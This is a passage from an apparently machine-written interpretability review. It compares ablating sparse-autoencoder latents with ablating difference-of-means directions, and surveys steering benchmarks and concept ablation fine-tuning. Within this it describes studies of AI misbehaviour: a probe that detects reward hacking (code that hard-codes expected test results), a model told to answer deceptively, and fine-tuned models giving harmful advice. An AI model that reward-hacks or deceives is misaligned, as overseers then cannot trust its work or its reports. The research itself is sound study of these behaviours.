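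The choice of latents therefore mattered much more than the choice between latents and a direction. Ablating only the closest latents gave a third of the direction's effect, and an experimenter who stopped there might have concluded that the SAE had missed most of what the direction represents. The weaker effect wasn't due to a smaller ablation, since the closest latents removed 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the latents that ranked high on both lists. Guo and colleagues found a similar gap in other models, where latents chosen by their probe coefficients typically had a coefficient more than 100 times as large as the measured effect of a small push.

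Ablating larger sets of latents could flip more answers than ablating the difference-of-means direction. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated more of the latents that ranked high on both lists, ablating 54 flipped 27% of answers and ablating 96 flipped 31%. Ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, less than ablating 16 had. They attribute the drop to the lowest-ranked latents, which pushed the answer the other way.

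Ranking latents on half of the statements and ablating them on the other half gave the same order of results, but a narrower gap. Latents high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, latents ranked high by the direction alone flipped 8.5%, and random latents flipped 1.0%. The activation-based weights were trained on all the statements, so the 17.6% may be slightly too high. The training target was the component along the direction, not the model's answers, which limits how much the weights could have overfitted to the behaviour.

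Equal flip rates also don't prove that the latents and the direction carry the same content, because each ablation could flip a different fifth of the answers. Comparing the two ablations statement by statement would settle this. Ablating both at once would too, because the flip rate would barely rise if both ablations removed the same content.

#### What the flips were

In the sample of 800, ablating 16 latents flipped 90 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the latents control the output, but it is partly due to the model having answered mostly "True" before the ablation. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so the lean towards "False" is weaker than the raw counts suggest.

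The ablation made the model slightly more likely to follow its instruction to deceive. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which means that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The effect was strongest for Spanish-English translations, where 24% of answers flipped, and absent for plain statements about animals.

The same problem could affect a test of a fine-tuned trait. If "yes" is the harmful answer to most of the test's yes-or-no questions, an ablation that makes the model say "no" more often will lower the misalignment rate without changing the model's disposition. Adding questions for which "no" is the harmful answer would show whether this had happened.

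#### A direction that the SAE missed

Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a published probe that reads Qwen3-8B's activations to detect reward hacking, in this case code that passes the visible tests by hard-coding the expected results. The probe's average margin was 3.84, of which 1.00 came from the SAE's reconstruction and 2.84 (about 74%) from the reconstruction error, which ablating latents cannot change.

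As expected, removing 50 well-chosen latents flipped 33% of the probe's predictions when the probe ran on the SAE's reconstruction, but only 2% when it ran on the real activation. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether the SAE represents a signal before interpreting latent ablations. Their test covers the probe's predictions but not the code the model writes, so it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the missing 74%.

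### Removing concepts while the model learns

The insecure-code experiments on concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) involve a fine-tuned trait, but they intervene during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model normally. They then looked for directions that might represent unwanted concepts, using either an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. A person read the texts that scored highest on each direction and selected the directions whose texts were about subjects such as crime, violence or secrets. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again, projecting the selected directions out of its activations and gradients. The finished model runs without any projection.

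#### How PCA differs from a difference of means

They applied PCA to $\delta(x) = h_{M'}(x) - h_M(x)$, the change that fine-tuning made to the activation on each text. The average of $\delta$ is the between-model difference of means, $d_{\text{model}}$, and the two are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\,\delta^\top] = \operatorname{Cov}(\delta) + d_{\text{model}}\, d_{\text{model}}^\top.$$

Standard PCA subtracts the average activation difference first and uses only the covariance. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 units along a direction $a$ on every text, and along a perpendicular direction $b$ it adds 1 unit on half the texts and subtracts 1 unit on the other half. The difference of means is then $3a$. Standard PCA returns $b$ and misses $a$, because the change along $a$ never varies. Without the subtraction, PCA would put $a$ first and $b$ second. A success for PCA is therefore evidence for directions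 based on activation differences, but not necessarily for the mean difference itself.

#### Which source of directions worked better

Directions from both sources reduced emergent misalignment, and the models could still write insecure code. PCA worked better on both models, cutting the misalignment rate 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, although the introduction to the same post gives a 10-fold reduction. Directions selected by a person worked better than random or top-ranked ones. Training on fewer examples did not explain the improvement, because CAFT models were much less misaligned than ordinary models that wrote equally insecure code.

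SAE directions worked better on two kinds of multiple-choice task, each with a misleading pattern in all the training data. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which in training always matched a gender stereotype about the profession in the sentence. In the other, the model saw two questions on different topics and had to learn which to answer. When the pattern was reversed in testing, ordinary fine-tuning often left accuracy near zero, and CAFT raised it to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on one task, where the model had to distinguish a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns and neither source gave a clean direction.

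The difference may arise because gender and sport are common in ordinary text, so an SAE is likely to have latents for them. A disposition to give harmful answers may be spread over many latents or partly missing from the dictionary, whereas PCA starts from whatever fine-tuning changed. kh4dien and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their SAE version projects out decoder directions whether or not the latents fire, so the experiment compares two sources of directions and does not test latent ablation.

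#### The sign of the projection

Projecting out a subspace during training moves the activations and stops gradients from passing through the subspace. In later comments, Casademunt described experiments that separated these effects, using the PCA directions. In one of the two models, moving the activations while letting the gradients through worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, this did nothing, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit.

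Casademunt then replaced the projection during training with a constant vector based on the activations' average component in the subspace. Subtracting this vector prevented misalignment in the model for which moving the activations had been enough, while adding it prevented misalignment in the other model. In both cases, the vector had to be three to five times as long as the average component.

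Adding a trait vector during training makes the trait less necessary to learn, so the result suggests that the projection pushed one model towards misalignment and the other away from it. Casademunt offers this as a possibility but had not checked it by steering the models after training. The arbitrary signs of PCA directions cannot be the cause, because projecting out a direction has the same effect whichever way it points. A more likely cause is that the average component was on the misaligned side of zero in one model and on the opposite side in the other. If so, setting the component to its ordinary level instead of zero should remove the push in both models.

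These results complicate an argument in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Drake and Eberstadt propose that removing a persona direction during training helps when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and backfires when the harm is open, as in bad medical advice. But their evidence that it backfires comes from steering away from the direction, which does not set the component along it to zero. Projecting the direction out does, and might not backfire.

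Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty on SAE latents with steering along a persona vector during training, using the same model and the same six fields of bad advice. The penalty prevented more misalignment at the same level of performance on the narrow task. However, the penalty holds latents at their original levels, while steering adds a constant amount along the vector, so some of the advantage may come from this difference rather than from using latents.

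### Latents within a refusal direction

Refusal is a useful test case because researchers have studied the same models with both methods. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted one direction that separates harmful requests from neutral questions, and another that separates questions about the model's own instructions from neutral ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The first had a similarity of 0.68 with the difference-of-means direction for harmful requests, and the second had a similarity of 0.24.

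Ablating the latents associated with either direction weakened the matching kind of refusal and left the other almost unchanged, while ablating random latents had no effect. A difference-of-means direction can therefore mix components that an SAE separates. The samples were small, with 10 to 20 prompts per kind of refusal, and the result for questions about the model's instructions depended on how the answers were scored. Scoring with a classifier that looked for refusal phrases showed a large drop in refusals, but scoring with a language-model judge showed that many formal refusals had become softer evasions.

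Emergent misalignment could have a similar structure, since the latents that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o produced different types of harmful answers. If so, ablating one group of latents might remove the sarcastic answers but leave the criminal ones, while projecting out a difference of means would weaken both.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the two methods geometrically. For each of eleven categories of refusal, the researchers summed the contributions of the refusal-related latents on each prompt and compared the result with the category's difference-of-means direction. The average cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97. Many latents were common to all categories, and others were specific to a style or topic, such as legal disclaimers.

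The two ablations can have different effects even when the cosine similarity is high, because cosine similarity ignores length. If the chosen latents contribute $0.1v$, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1 with $v$, but ablating them removes only a tenth of the difference. The share of $\|v\|^2$ that the latents account for is a better guide.

### Four possible outcomes for a fine-tuned trait

Suppose an experimenter applies both ablations to a model organism at the same layer and tokens, using the same examples to choose the latents and to compute the difference of means. Both ablations might remove the trait, or only the directional one, or only the latent one, or neither. Each outcome has several possible explanations. The tests proposed below to distinguish these explanations are inferred from the algebra and from related experiments, and still need to be tried on a fine-tuned trait.

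Directional ablation subtracts $(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$. With $S$ for the chosen latents, the SAE divides this amount exactly by source:

$$h \cdot \hat v = b_{\text{dec}} \cdot \hat v + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot \hat v) + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(h)\,(d_i \cdot \hat v) + \varepsilon(h) \cdot \hat v.$$

An experimenter can multiply any one of these terms by $\hat v$ and subtract only that product. Tiwari and colleagues made the same division for their reward-hacking probe, but measured its effect on the probe's readout, not on behaviour. The encoder has to receive the real activation $h$, because Mayne and colleagues showed that it gives misleading results for a difference vector.

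In the three-dimensional example with $v = (2.6, 0.8, 1)$, the division also identifies the source of the side effects:

| Source | Amount along $\hat v$ in the trait average | Amount along $\hat v$ in the benign activation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.76 | 2.28 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.35 | 0 |
| Total removed by directional ablation | 2.90 | 2.28 |

Latent 2 causes all the damage to the benign activation, so subtracting only the contributions of latent 1 and the error would remove 74% of the difference and leave that activation unchanged.

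Latent ablation also subtracts something that directional ablation does not, namely the part of the chosen latents' contribution that is perpendicular to $\hat v$:

$$r_S(h) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\,\big(d_i - (d_i \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v\big).$$

Together these subtractions cover everything that either ablation removes, so their effects can indicate where the trait is represented:

| Where the trait is represented | Ablations that remove it | Single subtraction that should remove it |
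|---|---|---|
| Chosen latents, along $\hat v$ | Both | Chosen latents' amount along $\hat v$ |
| Other latents, along $\hat v$ | Directional only | Other latents' amount along $\hat v$ |
| Reconstruction error, along $\hat v$ | Directional only | Error's amount along $\hat v$ |
| Chosen latents, perpendicular to $\hat v$ | Latent only | $r_S(h)$ |
| One copy in other latents or the error, along $\hat v$, and another in the chosen latents, perpendicular to it | Neither | None |

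The amounts add up exactly, but their effects on behaviour need not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used the effects of single latents to predict how combinations of them would rank by their effect on a model answering exam-style questions. The predicted ranking agreed only moderately with the real one (a score of 0.59), and including interactions between pairs raised the score to 0.78. The experimenter should therefore test the subtractions together as well as singly, even if the SAE reconstructs well. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well single effects predicted joint ones.

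#### Both ablations remove the trait

The simplest explanation is that the latents and the direction represent the same thing. In that case, subtracting only the part of the chosen latents' contribution that lies along $\hat v$ should be enough to remove the trait, and subtracting $r_S(h)$ should do little. The two ablations could instead remove different things that the trait needs. For example, a model might give harmful advice only when one component represents recklessness and another represents the role of an adviser. Removing either would stop the advice, so subtracting $r_S(h)$ would have a large effect.

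Another check is to compare how the two ablations change the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* measures whether two latents from different SAEs change the output in the same way, and its error formula could also compare a set of latents with a direction. If both ablations stop harmful answers through the same mechanism, they should also change the probabilities of ordinary words in similar ways.

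General damage to the model could also explain this outcome, so both ablations need a test on unrelated questions and matched random controls like those Hoang and colleagues used for latents.

#### Only directional ablation removes the trait

In this case, the trait may be in the reconstruction error or in latents that the experimenter did not choose. If subtracting the error's component along $\hat v$ removes the trait, the SAE's latents don't capture it, and choosing different ones won't help. If subtracting the other latents' component works, the dictionary is adequate but the experimenter missed relevant latents, perhaps because of splitting or absorption. If the trait disappears only when both are subtracted, the model can produce it from either source.

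Ablating a direction may also work because the direction contains more than the trait, perhaps a confident tone or a general willingness to give advice. Removing either could stop harmful answers along with many harmless ones. Splitting the direction into contributions from the latents and from the error does not rule this out, since both can carry tone. The experimenter would need to test the ablated model on harmless requests that call for a confident tone or for advice.

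An unequal comparison can produce the same outcome. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, for example, Jalal-Kamali ablated latents at one layer but removed the direction at every layer. Repeating the directional ablation at only the latents' layer would show how much of its advantage came from the other layers.

#### Only latent ablation removes the trait

A difference of means misses anything that cancels in the average. Suppose the trait adds 2 units along a direction $a$ on medical questions and subtracts 2 units along it on financial ones, with equal numbers of each. Then $a$ does not appear in $v$, although two latents pointing in opposite directions could represent it perfectly. Subtracting $r_S(h)$ would remove the trait, and so would projecting out a difference of means computed on medical questions alone. Standard PCA of the activation differences would also find $a$, which may partly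 explain why it worked well in CAFT.

Alternatively, $v$ may include the trait but also so much topic or style that projecting it out leaves most of the trait in place. In that case, recomputing $v$ from answers matched for topic would make directional ablation work. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the sets of 54 and 96 latents flipped more answers than the truth direction did, so part of what those latents represent may lie outside that direction.

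Latent ablation can also seem more effective only because it does more damage. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared both methods on a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Ablating SAE latents reduced performance more than removing probe directions did, and removing probe directions had little or no more effect than removing random directions. But ablating the top-ranked latents had no more effect than ablating the same number of random latents, so the SAE had not located the computation.

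#### Neither ablation removes the trait

The model may encode the trait in two places, either of which is enough to produce it. Applying both ablations at once tests this, because it removes the copy along $\hat v$ and the one in the chosen latents. Counting answers alone can also miss a small effect. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Ablating 15 name-related latents together lowered its average preference for the right name from 3.71 to 3.33, but it still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it. Measuring a log-probability margin would reveal a similar partial effect on a trait.

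If the combined ablation also fails, the experimenter can replace the layer's whole activation with the original model's, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. If the trait then disappears, it depends on content in that layer that neither ablation removed. If the trait remains, its cause is in later layers or in information that attention carries over from earlier tokens.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also replaced only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Replacements in layers before the penalized one reduced misalignment much more than those in later layers, so part of the trait was present before the model began to answer. An ablation limited to the answer's tokens could miss that part.

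Both ablations also fail if the trait appeared because fine-tuning removed something that had prevented it. Restoring the silenced latents, or the component along $\hat v$, to their average levels in the original model would test this.

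## What steering benchmarks say about specificity and interpretability

Few studies have ablated both latents and a difference of means in one model, but several have steered the same model with both. In these comparisons, researchers usually add a direction to an ordinary model and check whether a concept appears in its answers. The results bear on two advantages researchers often claim for SAE latents: intervening on them disturbs less unrelated behaviour, and each latent comes with an explanation of what it represents.

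### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared a dozen methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. They drew 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE latents with short descriptions written by a language model. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma itself wrote 72 ordinary answers. The difference-of-means vector came from these examples, while the SAE method used the latent whose description supplied the concept.

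In the detection test, each method scored new passages for the presence of the concept. Some passages used a related word in another sense, to catch methods that respond to the word alone. In the steering test, Wu and colleagues added each direction while the model followed everyday instructions. A judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

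$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. They chose the strength separately for each method and concept, using five instructions, and measured the score on five others.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
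| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means beat the latents on both tests. On detection, most of the gap closed when Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best separated the labelled examples instead of relying on the descriptions. The SAE therefore usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but selecting by description picked a different one. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a method could do well on this test by responding to vocabulary.

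Choosing latents with the labelled examples did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered worse than either kind of latent. How well a method detects a concept is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers a model to produce that concept, which fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between latents that track input and latents that affect output.

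The steering scores are also very low. The lowest nonzero score an answer can get is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least 76% of the answers steered with a difference of means failed completely on one of the three criteria. At least 83% of the answers steered with the latents with matching descriptions did. AxBench shows that the difference of means failed somewhat less often, but both methods scored far below asking the model to mention the concept.

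The gap was also larger at the earlier layer of each model. The difference of means scored about 1.7 times as high as the latents there, but only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high at the later layer. Wu and colleagues had to use an SAE trained on the base model for the smaller model, but the pattern was the same in both models, so a mismatch between the SAE and the model doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss abstract concepts. A bad description disadvantages the latent, because the judge looks for a concept the latent does not represent. It does not hurt the difference of means in the same way, because GPT-4o-mini writes the examples used to compute it to fit the description.

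### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their work a partial rebuttal. They replaced the generated descriptions with the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts, dropped latents with little effect on the model's output, and then kept the best latent-tag pairs, up to 50 per forum.

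They tested these pairs on Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's scoring. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, for which AxBench reports 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. AxBench reports 0.191 and 0.140 for SAE latents. Prompting still did better than the latents, and the same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Two of the other changes probably matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each latent and describe AxBench as using one strength for all of them, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for each concept too. Jørgensen and Hansen also set the latent to a fixed value $\alpha$ and kept the reconstruction error, which gives

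$$h' = h + (\alpha - f_i(h))\,d_i.$$

On tokens where the latent is silent, this is the same as adding $\alpha d_i$, as AxBench does.

The choice of latents explains at least part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia descriptions, their chosen latents still steered better than random ones, even without the filter for effect on the output. Adding that filter improved steering only modestly. The new tags may also name easier concepts. Prompting did better with them too, perhaps because "baseball" is a simpler request than many generated descriptions.

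Jørgensen and Hansen repeated AxBench's original set-up with 100 random latents and got similar scores, so their reply doesn't show that AxBench's result was wrong. It shows that AxBench measured typical latents with their published descriptions, and that the best latents can do much better. The reply leaves open whether latents beat a difference of means, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not compute difference-of-means vectors for the new tags, and those vectors might also have improved.

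Other work supports the point about selection. When Arad and colleagues filtered latents by their effect on the output, SAE steering outscored the other methods that edit activations at layer 31 of the larger model, and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and improved on Arad and colleagues' filter in all three models tested.

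### One latent or many

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) built the vector and chose the latents from the same pairs of prompts, which makes the comparison fairer. For formatting tasks, one prompt in each pair included an instruction, such as answering in capitals, and the other did not. For maths, one prompt included eight worked examples. The vector was the average difference in activations within the pairs. To choose a latent, Xie listed the most active latents at the last token of each prompt and discarded those on both lists. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model received neither the instruction nor the worked examples.

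| Task | Mean difference | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format (9B) | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lower case (9B) | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All capitals (9B) | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K maths problems (2B) | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K maths problems (9B) | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| SVAMP maths problems (9B) | 56.0 | 70.8 |

Neither method was better overall. On SVAMP, steering with the mean difference made the model worse than it was without steering (64.7%), but the same kind of vector more than doubled its score on GSM8K. An experimenter who tested only one of these tasks could have concluded that mean-difference steering helps or that it hurts, depending on the task.

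The maths results may have little to do with representations of reasoning. The mean difference made the 9B model start its answers with "First", and inserting that word without steering gave 58.2% on GSM8K, almost the same as steering with the vector. In the 2B model, steering with the latent worked about as well as starting the answer with "Since". Xie also reduced the strength of latent steering over time, because a constant strength made the model repeat "Since". In one setting the strength fell from 400 to about 3 by the ninth token, so the latent acted mostly on the opening words.

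A single latent might perform worse than a difference-of-means vector because it carries only part of the concept. Liu and colleagues address this with neighbour integrated feature selection, which steers with groups of similar latents. The method takes the top-ranked latents as a core, adds the latents whose directions are closest to each core latent, and gives less weight to neighbours that are less similar to the core. It uses the same total number of latents as the ordinary top-ranked set.

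The largest gain came when Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B away from toxic text. The success rate was 62.8% without steering, 67.9% with a difference-of-means vector, 80.8% with the top-ranked latents and 85.3% when neighbours were included. However, on Gemma-2-2B, in a task where the prompt contradicts what the model has memorized, the difference-of-means vector scored 60.3%, slightly above every set of latents, with or without neighbours.

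These gains are relative to other sets of latents of the same size. Liu and colleagues did not steer with single latents, so their results do not show how much a group improves on a single latent. They do show that the similarity of the grouped latents matters. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, a core with its neighbours reached 70.2%, against 67.0% for the same core with random latents from the same pool and 65.6% for the core alone.

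### Whether a few latents are less entangled

The usual argument that latents are more specific is that a difference of means contains everything that differs between two sets of text, while a few well-chosen latents contain only the behaviour of interest. For this reason, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) build a steering direction from ten latents in *Right Token, Right Time*. They write that it is "expected to be less entangled with unrelated attributes" than a dense difference of means.

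They did not test this expectation, since they used the same direction throughout and varied only the tokens at which they added it. Their results also show that a direction made from a few latents can substantially degrade a model's output. When they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token, its perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is, where lower is better) on ordinary instructions rose from 23.0 to 41.2. One judge preferred the steered answers only 43% of the time.

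Using few latents doesn't by itself make a direction specific. Suppose later layers read some unrelated behaviour through a linear score with weights $b$. Adding $\alpha s$ to the activation changes that score by

$$\alpha\,(b \cdot s),$$

whether $s$ comes from one latent or from thousands. Combining latents can even remove side effects. Let $t$ be the trait's direction and $u$ an unrelated, perpendicular one, and let two latents have directions $t + u$ and $t - u$. Steering with either latent also changes $u$. If both latents fire more strongly on trait-showing text by the same amount, the difference of means is a multiple of $2t$ and leaves $u$ alone. In the earlier example of harmful answers that often mention crime, the difference of means was the less specific of the two. Which one is more specific has to be measured in each case.

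To compare specificity fairly, an experimenter would adjust both interventions until they change the target behaviour by the same amount, then measure the changes in a fixed set of other behaviours. If the effects on the target aren't matched, the weaker intervention will usually look more specific. For example, if ablating a latent reduces harmful answers by 10 percentage points and accuracy on factual questions by 1, while ablating a vector reduces them by 40 and 4, the vector may be just as specific and only have a stronger effect. Ablation has no strength setting, but an experimenter can subtract a fraction of the usual amount or vary the number of latents ablated.

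AxBench includes nearly this comparison. Wu and colleagues plotted the concept score against the instruction score as they increased the steering strength. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every instruction score. ReFT-r1 is a single dense direction, so by this measure the best trade-off came from training a direction for the task rather than from using few latents.

But the instruction score misses many side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, steered a model with an "alcohol" latent and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2 because AxBench rewards inserting the concept into unrelated answers. In a test of specificity, the warning would count as a side effect.

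The most direct evidence in favour of latents comes from *CorrSteer* (2025), which steered Gemma-2 2B on eight benchmarks and measured a side effect ratio, the share of changed answers that got worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.25 for three versions of its SAE method. It was higher for mean-difference steering, a difference that *CorrSteer* attributes to the vector's density. However, the ratio counts errors only on the task that the steering is meant to improve, so it does not measure changes in unrelated behaviour. The methods also differ in ways other than density, such as how they choose what to add.

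Steering with latents has not always been specific when researchers have measured unrelated changes. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steered a model that writes reports on medical images and had another language model judge what changed. Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones, and about 35% of cases showed no change. The study did not steer with a mean difference, so it doesn't compare the two methods' specificity. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict each latent's side effects before steering, which makes sense only if they vary between latents.

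In the closest evidence on fine-tuned traits, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty preserved the narrow behaviour better than Nadaf's projection did. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the latents.

### How the labels can be wrong

A latent's description reflects the texts that activate it, so it may be a poor guide to the latent's effect on the output. In Xie's results, the latent that worked best for writing in capitals had a description about rules and conditions in user agreements. Three other latents had descriptions related to JSON, but steering with them produced valid JSON 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time.

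The capitals latent was given the wrong description, possibly because user agreements often contain passages in capitals and the describing model described the legal text instead of the formatting. A latent for a fine-tuned trait could be misnamed in the same way if its strongest examples share a subject as well as a tone.

Descriptions can also make a useful latent look irrelevant. Liu and colleagues ranked latents for toxicity by difference in mean activation. According to Neuronpedia, the top three concern creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Only the fourth and fifth, for anger and for vulgar sexual language, seem related to the task. The first three might rank highly because of chance differences between the two sets of text, or their descriptions might be wrong, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

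Human labels have problems too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a post tagged "PhD" may also discuss Europe without being tagged for it, so a latent for Europe would seem to fire by mistake. They adjusted their matching score to allow for such omissions. They then checked the labels by steering, and on concept presence alone the latents came close to prompting. Steering supports a label better than a list of examples does, because it tests what the latent does. The judge can still make mistakes. When steered with a latent labelled "ornithology", the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave the answer zero for concept presence.

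Researchers name a difference-of-means vector after the contrast they intended between the two sets of text. That name is wrong to the extent that the sets differ in other ways. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so each vector may also include the difference between the two models' writing styles. Having the same model write both sets would remove this difference.

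Xie's JSON vector had such extra content. Every steered answer began with the string "fastjson", which the label "JSON format" does not suggest, so the label was incomplete, though not wrong. Putting that string at the start of the answer without steering worked less well than the vector, so the vector contained more than the string.

An experimenter can check a latent's label by testing whether the latent's effect on the output matches the description. To check the label on a difference-of-means vector, they can rebuild the vector from a new pair of text sets that keep the intended contrast but differ from the original sets in topic, author and style, and see whether the result is similar. A latent has the advantage of coming with examples that anyone who doubts the description can read. For a difference-of-means vector, a researcher has to find examples by searching for the texts whose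 activations extend furthest along it.

### From adding a concept to removing a trait

These benchmarks mostly measure whether a direction can produce a concept. Testing where a trait is represented requires removing something, so the two methods could rank differently on that task. Suppose a latent points exactly along the trait's direction but accounts for only a tenth of the trait. It would steer perfectly, because the experimenter can raise the strength, but ablating it would remove only that tenth.

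To test removal, the benchmarks would need a different operation and prompts on which the unaltered model already shows the behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen's formula becomes latent ablation when $\alpha = 0$, but most of their concepts are absent from answers to everyday instructions. A baseball latent, for example, is presumably inactive when the model explains how to calculate a tip, so ablating it would change nothing.

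Experiments on reducing toxicity are closer to ablating a trait, because some toxicity is present before the intervention. In both models that Liu and colleagues tested, sets of latents reduced toxicity more often than a difference-of-means vector did. But both methods steered the model away from toxicity with a fixed vector, which can suppress a behaviour without removing its source.

The radiology study gives some evidence that results from steering with one sign carry over to the other. Across 67 latents, the on-target effects of positive and negative steering were strongly correlated (0.90). The correlation may be weaker for fine-tuned traits, given the asymmetry that *Delta-Crosscoder* and Vetter and colleagues found in misaligned models.

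AxBench's concepts also differ from a fine-tuned trait. Most are topics or kinds of wording, which a judge can recognize in one sentence, and the models had no special training to produce them. A fine-tuned trait appears in only some answers, and the SAE may not fully capture it.
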